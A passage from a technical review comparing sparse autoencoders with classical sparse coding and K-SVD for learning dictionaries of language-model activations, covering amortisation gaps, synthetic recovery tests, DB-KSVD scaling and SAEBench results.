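where μⱼ is the average of those activations after scaling each one to unit length. The variance is 0 if they all point the same way and approaches 1 if their directions cancel out. The method sorts the atoms by this number into eight groups, gives each group its own encoder and its own TopK limit, between one and six atoms in their example, and fine-tunes the result. The decoder is common to all groups.

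On Pythia, LocA-SAE has the best splitting and absorption scores of the three methods in the table, without any iterative steps. But less amortisation is probably not the reason. An ordinary encoder already has a separate row of weights for every atom. If each group's encoder is linear, stacking all eight gives one ordinary encoder, and the remaining differences are the limits per group and the extra training. High angular variance is also only a rough sign that an atom has several meanings, because an atom for one broad concept would have it too.

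Their results also show that lower error does not guarantee better features. With a BatchTopK SAE, which limits the total number of active atoms across a batch of activations, increasing the ISTA steps from 5 to 50 cut the squared error from 0.477 to 0.046, but absorption rose slightly from 0.110 to 0.121. On Pythia, the grouped encoder had almost five times the error of the ISTA codes but less than half the absorption. During SAE training, the average amortisation gap fell, but the measures of splitting and absorption did not consistently improve. If the gap caused these faults, one would expect them to shrink with it.

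### What a lower error proves

If a different encoder achieves a lower error with the same dictionary and under the same constraints, the SAE has an amortisation gap. The studies above leave little doubt that such gaps exist on real activations. The typical gap appears to be about a third of the squared error, though this estimate comes mainly from small or briefly trained SAEs.

Swapping the encoder doesn't change the atoms, so it cannot show whether they are good or bad. Using the same solver with two dictionaries, as in the DeepMind comparison, can show which one allows better reconstructions, but that dictionary need not have better atoms. Mencattini and colleagues cite a trade-off in which, for a fixed number of active atoms, the dictionary with the lowest error can be one whose atoms mix several concepts.

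The solver may also lower the error by fitting noise, and testing on held-out activations doesn't prevent this. Held-out data can show that a dictionary has memorised its training set, but the solver fits a new code to each test activation, including its noise. With thousands of atoms to choose from, it can fit much of that noise. Suppose 4,096 atoms and the activation all point in random directions in 512 dimensions, so there is no structure to find. The 64 atoms with the largest inner products with the activation, refitted by least squares, would still explain nearly half of its squared length, compared with an eighth for 64 atoms chosen at random. An encoder also exploits such chance matches, but a more thorough search finds more of them.

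A solver that starts using dead atoms may also not be revealing new features. If an atom was never used during training, its direction may be meaningless, but using it still lowers both the error and the number of dead atoms.

The gains in loss recovered show that the solver restores information the language model uses, but not that the chosen atoms describe that information, because any reconstruction closer to the original activation tends to score better. For one feature, the DeepMind team found that the encoder and the solver agreed well on strong activations, but their weak activations were barely correlated. Inspecting a few features by hand revealed no obvious difference in how interpretable the two sets of codes were. The encoder and the solver thus disagree mostly on weak coefficients, which a single pass is most likely to get wrong and which are easiest to confuse with noise.

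Swapping the encoder on real activations cannot show which method finds the true codes, because nobody knows what they are. They are known for synthetic data, where the dictionary matters more than the encoder. Vafaii and colleagues point out that replacing the encoder in controlled experiments did not close the gap in recovering the true features.

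## Testing recovery on data with a known dictionary

Researchers test whether a method finds the true atoms and codes by generating data for which they know both. They choose a dictionary, draw sparse codes at random, multiply the two, and train the method only on the resulting activations. On easy data, SAEs find nearly all the true atoms. On harder data, they can miss almost all of them, though in one set of tests a method built on classical sparse coding still found nearly every atom.

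### Building the data

To generate data from a known dictionary, researchers must choose the directions of the atoms, how many are active in each sample, which ones occur together, how large their coefficients are, and how much noise to add. Most studies take the easiest options, picking the active atoms independently, adding no noise, and drawing the directions at random, which makes the atoms nearly perpendicular when there are many dimensions.

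Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) treat data with a known dictionary as a lower-bound test in *SynthSAEBench*. A method that fails when activations really are sparse sums of fixed directions is unlikely to work on a language model. Success is much weaker evidence that a method will work there, because real activations may be harder in ways that nobody has thought to imitate.

The problem also has to be solvable. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues gave a solver the true dictionary, it began to find the codes at about d = 2k ln(m/k) dimensions, as described earlier. With far fewer dimensions, even that solver misses many codes, so a low score is little evidence of a flaw in the SAE.

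### Locating the fault

Cosine similarity evaluates only the dictionary. The Hungarian algorithm pairs each true atom with a different learned atom to maximize total similarity, and the score is the average cosine of the pairs. A learned atom halfway between two perpendicular true atoms has a cosine of 0.71 with each. A random dictionary would still score above zero, because the matching favors pairs that happen to be similar. It would score roughly a third with 100 atoms in 47 dimensions, and about 0.13 with 12,288 atoms in 768 dimensions.

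Support precision and recall measure how well the encoder chooses atoms. Precision is the share of the code's atoms that are truly active, and recall is the share of the truly active atoms that the code includes. An encoder that activates every atom has perfect recall but very low precision.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) depends on both the dictionary and the encoder. It is the correlation across samples between the true and learned coefficients, averaged over matched pairs. Correlation ignores scale, so an encoder that outputs half of every true coefficient still scores 1.

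A low MCC therefore doesn't show whether the dictionary or the encoder failed. Barin-Pacela and colleagues describe two cases that can produce the same MCC. In one, the atoms are right but the encoder activates the wrong ones, so cosine is high and precision is low. In the other, the atoms point in the wrong directions and the encoder compensates by spreading each feature over several overlapping atoms, so cosine is low and precision may be moderate.

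MCC refers to different measures in different papers. O'Neill and colleagues report an MCC for both the dictionary and the codes, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) use the name for the cosine between atoms. Here MCC always refers to coefficients. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* adds that recovery percentages from different data and matching rules aren't on a common scale, and that the k that gives the best atoms may not give the best codes.

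### Sixteen atoms in eight dimensions

O'Neill and colleagues generated data from a dictionary of 16 atoms in 8 dimensions, with exactly three atoms active in each sample. In three settings, they compared three methods: an SAE with a ReLU encoder, the same SAE with a hidden layer added to its encoder, and sparse coding, which solves for the codes directly.

| Known in advance | Result |
|---|---|
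| True codes, used as training targets | The encoder with 1,024 hidden units ended about 0.1 MCC above the SAE encoder |
| True dictionary | The larger encoders ended nearly 10% above the SAE encoder, and a solver started from the SAE's codes did best |
| Neither | Sparse coding ended more than 10% above every other method on the codes |

The first setting tests only what the encoder can compute. A linear encoder fell short even when trained to output the correct answers, as the theorem in an earlier section predicts.

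In the third setting, which is the normal one for dictionary learning, the choice of method also affected the atoms. Sparse coding and the model with the larger encoder both learned dictionaries about 10% better than the SAE's. Since that model differed from the SAE only in its encoder, this is direct evidence, on a tiny problem, that a weak encoder can lead training to worse atoms. The larger encoder's codes were only slightly better than the SAE's.

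The differences between methods are more informative than the scores. Even with the true dictionary, the best MCC was only about 0.75. This is probably in part because the data had 8 dimensions, while recovery needs roughly 2k ln(m/k), which is 10 here, although the formula is rough for such small numbers. The signs of the coefficients may also have limited the scores. O'Neill and colleagues describe the coefficients as draws from a standard normal distribution, so half would be negative, and a ReLU can't output negative numbers. A code that is exact for positive coefficients and zero for negative ones would have an MCC of 0.73.

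Sparse coding's lead may also be an underestimate, since their solver was the plain gradient method criticised earlier. When they ran a standard software library that alternates LARS with dictionary updates, it did clearly better than all their own implementations on both the atoms and the codes. But they didn't test a TopK SAE, so the lead could instead be an overestimate.

They then varied the number of atoms and dimensions, with three or nine atoms active. Sparse coding beat the SAE in almost every setting, and by the widest margin where the codes are in theory recoverable.

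A larger run used 500,000 samples and 1,000 atoms in 200 dimensions, with 20 atoms active per sample. 156 dimensions are enough according to the formula, so an iterative solver should be able to find these codes. The gap between the SAE encoder and the larger encoders was slightly wider than in the small problem. But this run used the true codes as training targets, so it did not test dictionary learning at that size.

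In a heavy-tailed variant, some atoms were active more often than others and had larger coefficients, following a Zipf distribution, in which frequency is inversely proportional to rank. This made the task easier when the codes were known, and the larger encoders' MCC rose from about 0.6 to 0.8. When neither the codes nor the dictionary was known, the task became harder, and scores fell from 0.7–0.8 to 0.5–0.6. Sparse coding's lead shrank, but the methods ranked in the same order. The training set had only 1,024 samples, so it contained few examples of the rarest atoms.

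### Combinations missing from the training data

Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a test of generalisation. In their main setting, each 47-dimensional sample combines 10 of 100 atoms, with coefficients spread evenly between 0 and 1. Atoms from both halves of the dictionary appear in the training data, but atom 1 occurs only with atoms from the first half. In the test data, it occurs only with atoms from the second half.

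A method that has learned the right atoms and solves for each code separately should handle new combinations of atoms as well as familiar ones. A trained encoder may instead rely on which atoms usually occur together. Barin-Pacela and colleagues illustrate this with three atoms in two dimensions, leaving one of the three pairs out of training. An encoder with an extra layer of 256 units recovered the two pairs it was trained on almost perfectly, but mapped every sample of the missing pair onto one of those two. The hidden layer that helped in O'Neill and colleagues' tests can therefore improve scores on familiar data without improving inference in general.

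To find out how well any method could do, they ran FISTA with the true dictionary. On familiar combinations, its MCC was at least 0.95 at every dictionary size from 50 to 10,000 atoms. They also trained a classifier on the codes to predict whether the coefficient of atom 1 was above 0.5, and it was right about 97% of the time on the new combinations. So the activations contain enough information for good recovery, and a method that does worse has a poor dictionary or poor inference.

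They separated the two by swapping the encoder. They also tested DL-FISTA, which alternates FISTA with dictionary updates and uses no encoder.

| Dictionary | Codes from | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | Its own encoder | 0.15–0.4 |
| SAE | FISTA | 0.15–0.4 |
| DL-FISTA, small problems | FISTA | 0.75–0.95 |
| True dictionary | FISTA | at least 0.95 |

Starting FISTA from the encoder's code instead of zero made no difference after 100 steps, as expected for a convex problem. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the SAE's dictionary is the bottleneck. The cosine similarities between learned and true atoms support this conclusion. With 100 atoms, they were above 0.9 for DL-FISTA and ranged from 0.33 to 0.93 for SAEs, depending on the type of SAE. Rescaling the learned atoms didn't help because they already had the right lengths.

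More data helped DL-FISTA but not the SAEs. With 100 atoms, DL-FISTA's MCC rose from about 0.5 with 100 training samples to 0.98 with 1,000. The ReLU and TopK SAEs' MCC levelled off between 0.35 and 0.45, even with 100,000 samples. The JumpReLU SAE's MCC fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1.

However, some of these SAEs were poor ones because their codes weren't sparse. With small dictionaries, the ReLU and JumpReLU encoders switched on about 90% of all atoms. Their precision was about 0.1, the same as picking atoms at random when 10 of 100 are active. SAE training used a sparsity penalty of 0.0001, a thousandth of FISTA's. An SAE that uses nearly every atom for every sample isn't solving a sparse problem, so nothing pushes its atoms towards the true ones. Barin-Pacela and colleagues noticed the mismatch and varied FISTA's penalty, but that changes only the search for codes, not the dictionary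 an SAE has already learned with too weak a penalty.

Varying the penalty also made the encoder swap look more useful. With 5,000 atoms, the best penalty raised the MCC of some SAEs from about 0.25 to 0.4, still far below the 0.95 that FISTA reached with the true dictionary.

### Where DL-FISTA fails too

DL-FISTA did well only on small problems. With up to 500 atoms, a classifier trained on its codes was right 92% of the time on new combinations, against 83% for one trained directly on the activations. With 10,000 atoms, DL-FISTA's MCC fell to about 0.3. It did about equally badly on familiar and new combinations, which again suggests that the errors come from the dictionary.

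At 5,000 atoms, the average cosine of DL-FISTA's dictionary was about 0.25. Whether this is better than chance depends on the number of dimensions, which the paper leaves unclear. The 47 dimensions of the main setting fit the formula 2k ln(m/k), which would give 124 dimensions for 5,000 atoms. Random directions would then score about 0.3, so DL-FISTA would have learned essentially nothing. But the description of the experiment implies that dimensions grew in proportion to atoms. Random directions would then score below 0.1, so DL-FISTA would have learned a little.

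These runs used only 5,000 training samples, so they are weak evidence about the limits of classical methods. They do show that solving for each code separately isn't enough to learn a good dictionary.

### The TopK exception

The TopK SAE, which limits how many atoms it uses for each input, learned a much better dictionary than the other types. With 100 atoms, its average cosine similarity was 0.93, and about 90% of its atoms were close to true ones. Its encoder was less accurate. Its support precision was 0.49, so about half of the atoms it chose were wrong.

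Barin-Pacela and colleagues also used SAE dictionaries as starting points for DL-FISTA. With 100 atoms, DL-FISTA began at an MCC of 0.87 from the TopK dictionary and reached 0.94 within five rounds. From a random dictionary, it began at 0.30 and took about 50 rounds to reach the same score. ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries saved 20 to 50 rounds. All starting points led to the same final score, so the SAE dictionaries were incomplete solutions that classical updates could finish. With 5,000 atoms or more, starting from an SAE dictionary no longer helped, because no starting point led to a good dictionary.

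The 0.87 appears to be FISTA's score with the TopK atoms before any update to them. In the experiment on training data, with the same numbers of atoms and dimensions, the TopK encoder scored at most about 0.45. If the two runs are comparable, replacing the encoder with FISTA roughly doubled the MCC, and the general finding that replacing the encoder doesn't help would apply only to bad dictionaries.

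The paper contradicts itself on whether the TopK dictionary stays good as the number of atoms grows. The text states the advantage "vanishes at scale", but the caption of a figure comparing dictionary sizes states that TopK's cosine stays above 0.9 at every size. The caption for training curves with 5,000 atoms states that neither the SAEs nor DL-FISTA reaches a high cosine.

The caption is probably wrong, because the support measurements fit the text better. With 5,000 atoms, the TopK encoder picked about ten per sample, which is the right number, but its precision was 0.03. If the atoms had been nearly correct, the encoder should have done better than that, and FISTA should have found most of the right codes. The conflict matters because a TopK dictionary with a cosine above 0.9 at 5,000 atoms would refute the claim that SAEs fail to learn dictionaries of that size.

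### Thousands of atoms and a million samples

In October 2026, Choi, Lim and colleagues ran a larger and more systematic test in *Beyond SAEs*. They generated data from dictionaries of four sizes, ranging from 3,072 to 12,288 random atoms in 768 dimensions, with 60 atoms active on average. Coefficients were positive and log-normally distributed, so most were moderate and a few were large. For each dictionary size, they tried four frequency patterns, from equally common atoms to a strongly unequal Zipf distribution. They trained six types of SAE on a million samples for five epochs. By the formula, even the largest dictionary needs only 639 dimensions, so the codes were recoverable from the 768 available.

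The SAEs did well when the dictionary was small and its atoms were equally common, but much worse as the dictionary grew or the atoms' frequencies became less equal. In a test with equally common atoms, Choi and colleagues then replaced the encoders of two SAEs with FISTA.

| SAE | True atoms | Cosine | MCC with encoder | MCC with FISTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.833 | 0.975 |
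| ReLU | 9,216 | 0.777 | 0.555 | 0.672 |
| ReLU | 12,288 | 0.367 | 0.157 | 0.168 |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.982 | 0.862 | 0.947 |
| TopK | 6,144 | 0.810 | 0.611 | 0.669 |
| TopK | 12,288 | 0.181 | 0.023 | 0.023 |

The swap barely helps unless the dictionary is good, which explains why O'Neill and colleagues found it useful and Barin-Pacela and colleagues mostly didn't. In the last row, the cosine of 0.181 is barely above the 0.13 or so that random directions would score, so the dictionary was too poor for FISTA to help.

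The first row also supports the suspicion that a weak penalty hurt Barin-Pacela and colleagues' ReLU SAEs. The ReLU SAE in this row used 67 atoms per sample, close to the true 60, and learned 3,072 atoms almost perfectly. An SAE can therefore learn an excellent dictionary even though its encoder returns imperfect codes. For this kind of data, the encoder's errors seem to average out, at least until the dictionary gets too large.

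Choi and colleagues' own method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), has no encoder. For each batch, it runs FISTA with non-negative coefficients, then refits the coefficients of the atoms FISTA selected without the L1 penalty. It then updates the dictionary, adding a penalty on very similar atoms that are active in the same sample. ConSDL recovered the dictionary and the codes almost perfectly in all 16 settings.

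This is the clearest evidence so far of a dictionary gap on synthetic data, because the atoms were learnable from those million samples and the SAEs missed many of them. Better inference probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since one of the six SAEs, the MP-SAE, already chose its atoms by matching pursuit and also did worse on the harder settings. The penalty on similar atoms also suits a planted dictionary whose atoms are nearly perpendicular, and would be less suitable if true features overlapped.

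The experiments also produced a check that works without a known dictionary. Methods that found the true atoms learned similar dictionaries when retrained from a different random start. Across methods and settings, the correlation between this consistency and true recovery was 0.90 for atoms and 0.99 for coefficients. A method could still learn the same wrong atoms every time, so consistency doesn't prove that the atoms are right.

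### Learning atoms from imperfect codes

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active at a time. The SAEs had the right number of atoms and the right sparsity. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained 67 to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. A TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them in the paper's "constant" setting.

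By the formula, recovery needs about 200 dimensions here, twice as many as the data had, so an L1 solver would probably miss many codes even with the true dictionary. TopK learned the atoms anyway, which suggests that learning a dictionary doesn't always require finding every code. Each atom appears in many samples, so errors in single codes can cancel. The other three SAEs show that an SAE can explain 70% of the variance without learning the true atoms.

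In September 2026, Vompa compared three classical solvers as the inference step of dictionary learning. The planted dictionaries had 1,024 atoms in 64, 128 or 256 dimensions, with 1 to 49 active. In each of up to 100 rounds, Vompa drew 50,000 samples, found their codes with OMP, FISTA or ISTA, and updated the atoms with the method of optimal directions. The score was the cosine between matched atoms.

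The range of k is well chosen because it covers problems on both sides of the recovery limit. By the formula, codes should be recoverable up to about 6 active atoms in 64 dimensions, 15 in 128 and 39 in 256. Data is also plentiful, since each atom appears in about 490 samples per round when ten atoms are active.

Vompa presents the results only as curves, without giving cosine values or ranking the solvers, and the comparison is uneven. OMP was given the true k. FISTA and ISTA used an L1 penalty of 0.5 at every sparsity level, although the coefficients came from a standard normal distribution, in which 38% of values are smaller than 0.5 in absolute value. A penalty that large removes many weak atoms and shrinks the coefficients of the rest, which were not refit afterwards. FISTA also ran for 50 steps and ISTA for only 10. The test includes no SAE, so it provides little evidence about how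 SAEs compare with classical methods.

A separate experiment, with 1,024 atoms in 128 dimensions, does include SAEs. Vompa used the F1 score for the support to compare an ordinary TopK SAE, an MP-SAE and a new design, the IHT-SAE, which starts from the TopK code and refines it by iterative hard thresholding with trained step sizes. Vompa reports that this refinement recovers features beyond the limits of linear decoding. Each SAE was trained with its own dictionary, so the scores reflect differences in the atoms as well as in the search.

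### Correlated and nested features

In all the data so far, active atoms are mostly unrelated, but features of text are usually related. For example, text about a golden retriever is also about a dog and an animal, and it is seldom about a bird.

SynthSAEBench, the benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, includes such relations. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active per sample. Of the 16,384 features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees in which each feature has up to four children. A child can be active only when its parent is, and siblings are never active together. Features also have weak random correlations, and their frequencies range from 0.05% to 40% of samples.

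Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE with 4,096 atoms on 200 million samples each. They measured how well each learned atom detects its closest true feature. The best type, Matryoshka, peaked at an F1 score of about 0.88. Supervised probes, trained on the activations with the true labels of the 4,096 most common features, averaged 0.974.

A probe of this kind applies a threshold to a dot product, as an SAE's encoder does, so a single linear pass can detect these features almost perfectly. For this data, the weakness must be in what the SAEs learn without labels. The probes detect only whether a feature is active, so they don't show that one pass could also find the right coefficients.

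The MP-SAE had the lowest reconstruction error of the five but was poor at recovering features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the atoms overlap more. The other SAEs explained less of the variance in this setting, while the MP-SAE explained more, even though its cosine and F1 scores fell. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the MP-SAE exploits chance overlaps between features, which is the danger that the random-direction example in the previous section illustrates.

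This result counts against the assumption that better inference always leads to better atoms, but it may depend on the size of the dictionary. With 4,096 atoms for 16,384 features, at least three quarters of the features have no atom of their own. An atom that mixes several features may then reduce the error more than one that matches a single feature, and a stronger solver is better at exploiting such mixtures. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose the small dictionary deliberately because they expect language models to have more features than any SAE has atoms. The result doesn't show how matching pursuit would do with enough atoms, or how solvers that refit their coefficients would do.

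When features are nested, the true dictionary may not have the lowest loss. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, points out that for two nested features, the best solution to the exact sparse coding problem is known to merge them. A perfect optimiser would then fail the recovery test, and an SAE that passed it would have a higher loss.

Plascencia trained 200 SAEs on nested features to find out when they stop recovering the features and start merging them, but observed neither recovery nor merging. Reconstruction was almost perfect, but the best cosine between true and learned atoms was typically 0.5 to 0.7, below the 0.95 that counted as recovery. The learned codes used about ten times as many atoms as the true codes. The SAEs had found neither the true dictionary nor the best sparse one. The dense codes suggest that the sparsity penalty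 was too weak in the ten combinations of settings Plascencia tried, out of 165 planned.

### How realistic the data are

The table sets the size of each problem against the number of dimensions that the formula 2k ln(m/k) asks for.

| Data | Dimensions | True atoms | Active | Dimensions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill and colleagues, main tests | 8 | 16 | 3 | 10 |
| O'Neill and colleagues, larger run | 200 | 1,000 | 20 | 156 |
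| Barin-Pacela and colleagues, main tests | 47 | 100 | 10 | 46 |
| *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* | 100 | 3,200 | 20 | 203 |
| Choi and colleagues | 768 | 3,072–12,288 | 60 | 472–639 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 768 | 16,384 | 34 | 420 |

The first and third problems are far smaller than any in a language model, and all their atoms are about equally common. The missing combinations in Barin-Pacela and colleagues' data are realistic, since a language model regularly processes new combinations of familiar concepts, but they involve only one atom. Choi and colleagues' data have the dimensions of a small language model such as GPT-2 and include rare atoms, but the active atoms are independent of one another.

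Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's data are the most realistic of the six. They matched the average length of the activations to that of a layer of Pythia-160M, and they estimate that their features overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. But even in these data, the feature directions are random. The features for "dog" and "golden retriever" are active together but point in unrelated directions, whereas related concepts in a language model can have similar directions. A single pass and an iterative solver should differ most when directions are similar, so these tests could understate the advantage of iterative inference. They could also overstate it, because every activation is an exact sum of a few atoms plus at most a constant, which leaves no other structure or noise for a thorough search to fit.

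## K-SVD at the scale of language models

Tests on synthetic data show that SAEs can miss atoms that a better method would find, but nobody knows how closely such data resemble real activations. A more direct check is to run a classical algorithm on a language model's activations and compare the result with an SAE's. Earlier K-SVD programs handled only hundreds of dimensions and tens of thousands of samples, too few for this. In May 2025, Valentin and colleagues released DB-KSVD (double-batch K-SVD), which handles thousands of dimensions and millions of samples. It scored about as well as SAEs on most of a standard benchmark. In the version published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Valentin and colleagues conclude that SAEs "do find strong solutions to the dictionary learning problem".

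### How DB-KSVD saves time

DB-KSVD alternates between the same two steps as K-SVD. It finds the codes with matching pursuit, then refits each atom to the activations that use it.

The program finds codes for a whole batch of activations at once. The matrix product DᵀY gives every atom's score for every activation. The program also stores DᵀD, so each pursuit step can update the scores with little computation, as described earlier. For 65,536 activations from Gemma-2-2B, with 4,096 atoms and k = 20, DᵀY takes about 620 billion multiplications, DᵀD takes 39 billion, and all the pursuit steps together take about 5 billion. An SAE's encoder also computes a product the size of DᵀY, so the greedy search takes only about 7% more arithmetic than the encoder.

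The search stops just before it would add a (k + 1)th atom. Until then, it can reselect atoms already in the code and correct their coefficients, which partly makes up for the lack of a least-squares refit.

The original K-SVD updates atoms one after another. DB-KSVD shuffles them and updates them in parallel batches, with one atom per worker. The main experiments used 128 workers, which share their results between batches, so a pass through 4,096 atoms takes 32 rounds instead of 4,096 sequential updates. The result differs mathematically from the original algorithm's, but Valentin and colleagues found that convergence was not much slower.

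Each update needs only the largest singular value of the error matrix E and its singular vectors, so a full singular value decomposition computes far more than necessary. DB-KSVD can instead form EEᵀ, a d × d matrix whose size doesn't depend on how many activations use the atom. An iterative method then finds the leading eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying vectors by this matrix.

Finally, every pass uses a fresh batch of activations instead of the whole dataset. In a fixed amount of time, many passes over moderate batches worked better than a few passes over very large ones.

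The table gives the time for one batch of 65,536 Gemma activations on a machine with 128 virtual processors. Valentin and colleagues extrapolated the times for ordinary K-SVD from a smaller problem.

| Atoms | k | Average activations per atom | DB-KSVD | Ordinary K-SVD, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 20 | 320 | 5.5 seconds | 18 hours |
| 4,096 | 40 | 640 | 10.9 seconds | 28 hours |
| 4,096 | 80 | 1,280 | 338 seconds | 44 hours |
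| 16,384 | 20 | 80 | 17.1 seconds | 21 hours |
| 16,384 | 40 | 160 | 21.5 seconds | 36 hours |
| 16,384 | 80 | 320 | 42.0 seconds | 72 hours |

Valentin and colleagues report that a full run of 40 batches takes about 8 minutes with 4,096 atoms and k = 20, compared with an estimated 30 days for ordinary K-SVD. This is the most favourable case. With the same number of atoms and k = 80, a full run takes almost four hours, and the speed-up falls from about 12,000 times to about 500. Valentin and colleagues attribute the slowdown to more activations using each atom, which makes E wider.

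A graphics processor slowed the program down on batches of this size but sped it up on larger ones. For a batch of about a million activations, with 4,096 atoms and k = 20, it cut the time from 24 minutes to 3. K-SVD is therefore no longer too slow to use for dictionaries of a few thousand atoms.

### The data and the Matryoshka version

Valentin and colleagues learned dictionaries from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and from Pythia-160M, whose activations have 768 dimensions. They used 4,096 or 16,384 atoms and set k to 20, 40 or 80. Each run used 2.6 million activations from running the models on the Pile, a large public collection of text.

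The reconstruction error had mostly stopped falling after about 1.3 million activations, whatever the k or the number of atoms. This may seem to conflict with the theory described earlier, in which the number of samples needed grows with the square of the number of atoms. But that theory is about how accurate the atoms are, and the error can level off before the atoms are accurate. (In a blog post about the paper, Valentin and colleagues state the relationship the wrong way round, with the number of recoverable atoms growing as the square of the number of samples.)

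Common features have plenty of data. With 4,096 atoms and k = 20, the average atom appears in 12,800 codes over the full run. But a feature that occurs once in ten million tokens has only about a one in four chance of appearing at all. If it does appear, one example will hardly change the average error, so we can't tell from a flat error curve whether the dictionary has learned such features.

Valentin and colleagues also tested a Matryoshka version of DB-KSVD. For 4,096 atoms, it splits the dictionary into groups of 256, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 atoms and gives each group an equal share of k. The first group learns to reconstruct the activations, the second learns to reconstruct what the first leaves unexplained, and so on. With k = 20, each code therefore uses at most four atoms from each group during training. At test time, a single run of matching pursuit selects atoms from the whole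 dictionary with no limit per group.

### The six measures

Valentin and colleagues compared the dictionaries with SAEs using six of the eight measures in *SAEBench*, a public benchmark. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) defined the eight measures and applied them to more than 200 SAEs.

Loss recovered is the same measure as in the encoder swaps.

Autointerpretability tests whether a short description can capture what activates an atom. One language model reads passages that activate the atom and writes a description. A judge model then uses the description to predict which passages in a new set activate the atom, and the score is the judge's accuracy.

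The absorption test uses the first letters of words. A supervised probe finds the direction in the activations that represents, for example, "starts with S". The test then looks for words where the probe detects the letter but the dictionary's main atoms for that letter are inactive and another atom supplies the direction. An atom for the word "short" might do this, since the word always starts with S.

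Sparse probing tests whether single atoms match known concepts, such as a profession, a sentiment or a programming language. For each concept, the method uses the atom whose average activation differs most between examples with and without the concept, and trains a classifier on that atom alone. Some versions use two or five atoms.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned a misleading shortcut. If all the professors in its training data are men and all the nurses are women, the classifier relies partly on gender to tell the professions apart. The test then zeroes out the atoms most related to gender and measures how much the classifier improves on balanced data. A dictionary with separate atoms for gender and profession should do well.

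RAVEL tests whether one fact can be changed without affecting related facts. It copies selected coefficients from the code for "Tokyo" into the code for "Paris". Ideally, the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives its language as French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same.

### Results on SAEBench

The table summarises the results for Gemma-2-2B. Dictionaries have 4,096 atoms unless marked as having 16,384. The benchmark's ReLU SAEs are the basic type, and its Matryoshka SAEs use BatchTopK.

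| Measure | DB-KSVD against ReLU SAEs | DB-KSVD against Matryoshka SAEs | Effect of Matryoshka groups on DB-KSVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Better | Similar | Slightly worse |
| Autointerpretability | Worse | Worse | Better, but little change with 16,384 atoms |
| Absorption | Better | Similar; with 16,384 atoms, much better than almost all SAEs | Better |
| Sparse probing | Better except in one case | Similar | No clear change reported |
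| SCR | Better | Similar | Slightly worse |
| RAVEL | Better | Similar | No clear change reported |

Valentin and colleagues found similar trends on Pythia-160M, although they had no SAE scores to compare with on RAVEL.

Beating ReLU SAEs is not very impressive, since Karvonen and colleagues found that other designs beat them on five of the eight measures. The Matryoshka SAE is a stronger baseline, and with about 65,000 atoms it was the best SAE on five of the eight. But Karvonen and colleagues caution in a March 2025 update to the benchmark's web page that its advantage may shrink or disappear in smaller dictionaries, and Valentin and colleagues tested only smaller ones.

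Limited training data, rather than good optimisation, may explain DB-KSVD's low absorption with 16,384 atoms. The web page reports that absorption gets worse as SAEs train for longer, and the SAEs in the benchmark trained on 500 million tokens, almost 200 times as much data as DB-KSVD used. An atom for "short" can't absorb the letter S if the dictionary hasn't learned that atom yet. The first ReLU SAEs in the benchmark also showed little absorption, and Karvonen and colleagues later concluded that this was because many of the SAEs' atoms were dead.

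In this comparison, DB-KSVD used matching pursuit to infer codes, while the SAEs used their trained encoders. The encoder swaps described earlier typically removed about a third of an SAE's squared error. If the same holds here, equal scores on loss recovered could mean that the SAEs had better atoms but worse codes. Loss recovered may also be too insensitive to show the difference.

### Near-duplicate atoms

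Valentin and colleagues suspected that DB-KSVD's weak autointerpretability came from atoms that were too similar. For every atom, they calculated the largest inner product with any other atom. With 4,096 atoms, DB-KSVD's values were higher than those of the SAEs, especially at small k, and a noticeable number were close to 1, which means those atoms were almost exact copies of others. A single such pair voids the coherence guarantee for codes with more than one atom.

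Near-duplicate atoms would be hard to describe. If two atoms point in nearly the same direction, tiny differences between activations determine which one matching pursuit picks. Even with a perfect description of one atom, a judge would often predict that it is active on a passage where the other is active instead.

Matching pursuit also explains why the copies can persist. Once it has subtracted one atom, the residual is perpendicular to that atom and therefore nearly perpendicular to its copy, so the two seldom appear in the same code. The update refits each copy to its own set of activations and does nothing to push them apart. Choi and colleagues saw a related problem in ConSDL, the encoder-free method from the previous section, where several atoms converged to similar directions. Their remedy penalises similar atoms only when both are active in the same code, so it would probably miss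 most of the copies in DB-KSVD.

The Matryoshka version had far fewer near-duplicate atoms than the plain version and better autointerpretability. With 16,384 atoms, even the plain version had relatively few near-duplicates, and the Matryoshka groups didn't significantly improve autointerpretability. Both results fit the suspicion that similar atoms lower the score. Valentin and colleagues say they can't tell whether the Matryoshka version scores better because its atoms are better or because matching pursuit finds better codes with them.

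The larger dictionary had fewer near-duplicate atoms, which is odd because more atoms in the same space should be more crowded. Lack of room therefore can't explain the near-duplicates in the smaller dictionary. Aharon and colleagues' original K-SVD replaces one atom in each near-duplicate pair with an activation that the dictionary reconstructs badly. Valentin and colleagues don't describe using this step.

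The comparison with SAEs may exaggerate the difference, because the formula that Valentin and colleagues give uses the largest inner product, not the largest absolute value. It therefore misses the pairs of nearly opposite atoms that, as Nelson and colleagues noted, SAEs often learn.

The copies also show that DB-KSVD had not found the best dictionary of 4,096 atoms. Removing one of two nearly identical atoms would barely raise the error, because the other could take its place. A new atom could then represent something the dictionary reconstructs badly. How much the error would fall depends on how many copies there are and on what could replace them.

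### Image models

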